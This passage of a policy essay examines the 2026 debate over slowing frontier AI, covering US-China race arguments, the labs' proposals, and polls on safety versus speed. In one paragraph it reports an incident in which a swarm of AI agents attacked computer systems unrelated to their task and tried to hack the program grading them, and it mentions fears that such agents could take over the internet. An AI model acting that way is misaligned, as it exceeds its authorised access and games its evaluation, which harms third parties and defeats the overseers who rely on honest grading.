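The chairmen's proposals would do fairly little to shield Anthropic and OpenAI from competition. Most private companies could still use Chinese models, and the American open-weight models the chairmen want would compete with the two labs on price. A total ban on Chinese models would help the labs' profits much more. CNAS opposes a total ban and prefers better testing and direct action against Chinese developers. Testing also offers a way to tell security measures from protectionism, because a standard that applies to every model in a sensitive system would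 exclude unsafe American models too.

Anyone making the second charge therefore needs to say which companies the race narrative serves. Nvidia used it to sell chips to China, and Nvidia's opponents used it to try to stop the sales. It has also helped justify rules that cost American companies a great deal, including the original chip controls and the new rule on foreign data centers.

In June 2026, Anthropic was itself subject to a security rule, an export-control order that restricted access to two of its models by nationality. The company found the restriction impossible to enforce on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide. It called the order disproportionate because other companies' models had the same capability. The Next Web wrote that this argument was much like the one in the open-weights letter that Anthropic declined to join a month later.

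## Calls for a slowdown in 2026 and the answer that China would win

In June 2026, the same month it had to switch off two of its models, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. OpenAI had taken a different position a day earlier, saying that democratic governments should set the rules and that no single lab or company should decide the pace, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic meant it, telling Scientific American that he thought Dario Amodei, the company's head, wanted "to keep going full speed ahead" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

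By September Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all publicly supported a slower pace. The politicians who turned them down used the argument that AI companies had been making in Washington for years, that China would win if the United States slowed down.

Many of the companies' own employees also wanted the option of slowing down. In July, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI research. They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the "need" to slow down with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned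 from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, dates the start of the public argument to Coxon's post, which had 172 million views.

### What Amodei asked for

Four days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but he feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

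Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the sort of access its employees have, so they could check whether it was keeping its promises. Anthropic committed to this at once. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI could advance unchecked, with government help because some kinds of agreement between competitors are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei wanted companies to spend longer making their models safe before going further, but none of the steps meant a halt to training.

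Amodei also wrote in the essay that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", a point he credited to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarizes the passage as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei wanted tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation.

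Under Amodei's limit, the total delay can't exceed the American labs' lead, whether they take it all at once or spread it over several years. Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger, but most estimates of the American lead in 2026 were between three and nine months. His own rule therefore excludes the slowdown he thinks would help most, unless something also slows China.

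An American slowdown might itself slow China, to the extent that Chinese labs copy American work. If half of their progress comes from copying, the United States could delay for up to a year without losing a six-month lead. Chip controls might also lengthen the lead. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that measuring the lead in months understates the American position, because the United States has about nine times China's AI compute. As AI takes over more research, that compute can run more AI researchers and experiments at once. The argument is weaker if China pools its compute while American companies keep theirs separate, an objection Parrack considers.

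Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but complains that Amodei never explains what China would be leading in, by how much, or how a better model would lead to military domination. Those are fair questions, since drones need factories, minerals and trained crews as well as software. Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI will obey Beijing. This is less fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei wrote that the Chinese projects would run the alignment risks, and that China could dominate democracies even if it avoided them.

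### How Washington answered

Altman and Musk supported Amodei within hours. According to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026), Altman promised that OpenAI would also bring in independent evaluators, and Musk wrote only "Dario is right".

President Trump did not join the calls for a slowdown. On September 13 he told reporters that the United States was leading China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way. The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, and said China was the only one happy about it. However, Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, reports that China's Foreign Ministry criticized the slowdown calls that same day.

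Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told CNN on September 13 that Congress could not impose a moratorium "because China will overlap us", as quoted in *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). Two days later he told reporters that the country would lose its edge under a moratorium, with serious consequences for "every American family". But Amodei had not asked for a moratorium. Johnson also said in the same conversation, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026), that AI needed independent auditors and more transparency from developers, which is quite close to Amodei's first step.

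Johnson also said of the companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should." This doesn't fit his argument about China, because if a slowdown would give China the lead, it would do so whether Congress ordered it or the companies chose it. David Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, similarly said that Altman and Amodei could control the pace without a regulatory framework. Both men were objecting to who would decide the pace, which has little to do with China. Amodei wanted the government involved because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its American competitors.

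Bessent was more moderate. He said that the labs should answer for what they create, but that the United States had to stay ahead of China. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) took this from a Reuters report. Bessent's position is also close to what Amodei had written, and the two differed mainly on whether the country could slow down at all without falling behind. Commentators who backed the president were blunter, as in the title *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026).

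### How Chinese commentators read it

Qi's article in Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, quotes several Chinese experts who thought the two American camps wanted the same thing. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, said that American officials were trying to preserve their country's dominance and that the companies wanted to stop competitors from catching up. He predicted that no company would slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, said that Americans were thinking in zero-sum terms and expected other countries to treat them as they would treat others.

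Another Global Times article, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), quotes Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University. Xin thought containing China was taking up American attention that should have gone to safety, and that a winner-takes-all approach would make it harder to agree on common rules. Many American advocates of cooperation would say the same.

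The Foreign Ministry's statement had a narrower target than some American coverage suggested. Scribner presents it as criticism of the calls to slow AI development, but Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) reports that the spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, was answering a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. Guo condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". A government could object to all three and still be willing to discuss a slower pace.

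State media choose which experts to quote, so a Global Times article is better evidence of what Beijing wants people to hear than of what its leaders think. Still, Chinese officials probably weren't reassured. Amodei offered restraint in the same essay where he asked for tighter chip controls and called a Chinese lead a grave danger, which would give plenty of support to anyone who already suspected that Americans wanted to hold China back. In an assurance game, an offer of restraint is useful only if the other side believes it, and a plan that limits the slowdown to the size of the American lead sounds to Beijing like a plan to keep the US ahead permanently.

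### Trump, Xi and a possible deal

The dispute came just before President Xi Jinping was due in Washington. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda because of worries about catastrophic risks. Johnson was sure the two presidents would discuss it and expected them to "make commitments to one another", but he rejected an international agency to regulate AI. Bessent was to lead the American side in a separate dialogue on AI that month. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, urged the two countries to use that dialogue to discuss losing control of AI models and how to moderate the speed of development, though the center did not expect a treaty.

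No agreement to slow down seems to have followed. On October 6, in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) was still explaining how the United States might get one. Salib argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle China to encourage a mutual deal. If Salib is right about second place, Amodei's third step conflicts with his own rule about the lead, because China would not sign an agreement designed to keep it behind, and an agreement that let China draw level would break the rule.

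Verification might help with part of this problem. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published in November by a group of Chinese and Western researchers, looks at past cooperation for ways each country could check whether the other was keeping its safety commitments. Better checks would make each side more confident in the other's restraint, but they can't make China accept second place.

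### Limits on capability

On November 30 Amodei published a second essay and OpenAI made its own proposal. Amodei now wanted federal law to require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and to set a speed limit on AI that improves itself. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei answered the argument that China would win by saying that the United States had other ways to hold China back and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. He also supported three bills on chip exports.

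Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objected that a slowdown inside the United States would not be enough. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think learning to align superintelligent AI will take many years, far longer than the American lead. They would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He and Lifland disagree largely about whether the United States should slow down before China agrees to do the same.

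OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a lab show it has adequate safeguards before it passes each limit. The Next Web reported this in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), along with Pachocki's idea of using perplexity as the measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4.

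Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but thought perplexity was easy to game and missed much of what makes models capable. He also warned that using it as the measure would push labs toward reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. A lab could presumably use that method to make a model much better at hacking without changing its perplexity much.

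Perplexity would have one practical advantage in dealing with China, because anyone can measure it without Beijing's permission on a model whose weights are public. But a limit that bound only American labs would still face the objection that China would win. If an American lab needed four months to show that its safeguards were adequate and a Chinese lab was three months behind, the Chinese lab would pass the limit first.

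### Whether the companies still own the argument

The September dispute could mean that politicians will keep making the race argument even without AI companies' support. In 2017 Altman told intelligence officials about a Chinese AGI project while asking them for billions of dollars. Nine years later, the president cited China to dismiss a policy that Altman supported. Trump and Johnson became, if anything, more insistent on the argument when three of the best-known AI executives asked for something else, which would be surprising if politicians had repeated it only because AI companies wanted them to.

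But the sponsors still held to most of the narrative. In May 2026 Anthropic was still writing that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. In September Amodei drew a different conclusion from the same premise. Johnson's answer also left the companies free to regulate themselves, which many in the industry had wanted all along. Trump also had his own reasons, apart from any lobbying, for wanting AI to grow rapidly.

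The other reading is that the call to slow down was itself commercial. Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets rules written to protect itself. According to Global Times, Amodei's essay appeared the day after news broke that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, hoping to raise $100 billion at a valuation of about $2 trillion. The newspaper also lists recent deals for computing power, including $45 billion with one supplier and more than $100 billion with Amazon. Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei about the dangers of commercial competition but points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning that competition.

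Slowing every company equally would still benefit the leader, which would have its newest AI capabilities to itself for longer. If one company is a month ahead of its nearest rival and every company then works at half speed, the rival needs two months to reach the same point. Strict testing rules may also cost small companies proportionally more than large ones.

The timing of the call before a share sale is weaker evidence that it was marketing. Anthropic had already raised the idea of a slowdown in June, and more than a thousand people at several companies had signed the July statement. Warning that its product could take over the internet would also be an unusual way for a company to promote its shares. One Chinese analyst suggested to Global Times that Anthropic could use the slowdown to explain away disappointing revenue, but that reasoning could make almost anything a company said before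 a share sale look like marketing.

The purchases of computing power don't show whether a company sincerely wants a slowdown either. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that does will keep going until the others agree to slow down, just as an insincere one would, because it would only lose its place by slowing down alone.

Amodei's requests in November are more informative. He wrote that any federal law should mainly be a floor that states could build on, and that complying with it should not protect AI companies from lawsuits. Those positions would cost Anthropic money and give up two things AI companies had most often wanted from Washington. They also go further than the bill Anthropic had circulated in October, which would have overridden state frontier safety laws. Criticism of that draft may have changed the company's mind, so the new positions are better evidence that public pressure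 works on Anthropic than that the company was always sincere. They do count against the idea that the call for a slowdown was simply a way to get weaker rules.

### Whether the public accepts the argument

The best-known experiment on how Americans respond to race talk predates ChatGPT. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 and published the results in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They randomly assigned respondents to read one of three messages or none. One message said the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, another warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, and the third appealed to common humanity.

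Everyone then judged two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this made an arms race worse. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if it had to give up some of its advantages. The messages did little to change people's answers, though those who had read about the risk of war favored cooperation over investment. Answers to the two statements were almost uncorrelated.

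This is mild evidence that race talk doesn't easily change public opinion, but the experiment could have missed a modest effect. With about 500 people in each group, a difference of less than roughly six percentage points on a yes-or-no question could easily be due to chance. A single paragraph is also a poor substitute for years of speeches and advertisements, and few Americans in 2018 had thought much about AI.

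More recent polls show a strong preference for safety over speed. In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to continue the work of the commission that had warned of losing AI leadership to China, so the question was probably not slanted against China hawks.

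The Future of Life Institute campaigns against building superintelligence, so it had more reason to want the result it got. In its survey of 2,000 adults in autumn 2025, 64 percent said developers should never build superhuman AI, or not until it was proven safe, and 5 percent wanted fast development without regulation. In an AP-NORC poll in October 2026, most adults said AI was developing too fast.

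These questions give people a choice between safety and speed, but Johnson asked them to choose between safety and beating China. Someone who picks rules in Gallup's survey might hesitate if the alternative were "stay ahead of China". A fair test would put the same question to two random groups and mention China to only one. It would also have to specify how much the rules would slow the country down, because a person might reasonably accept a three-week delay but not a three-year one.

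Politicians can ignore these polls to some extent, since people can prefer safety without voting on it. But some Republicans were already looking for a position closer to public opinion. Amy Kremer, a Republican National Committee member who chairs the group Humans First, responded to Johnson's CNN interview by asking for guardrails that protect children, workers and national security "while making sure China doesn't win the AI race".
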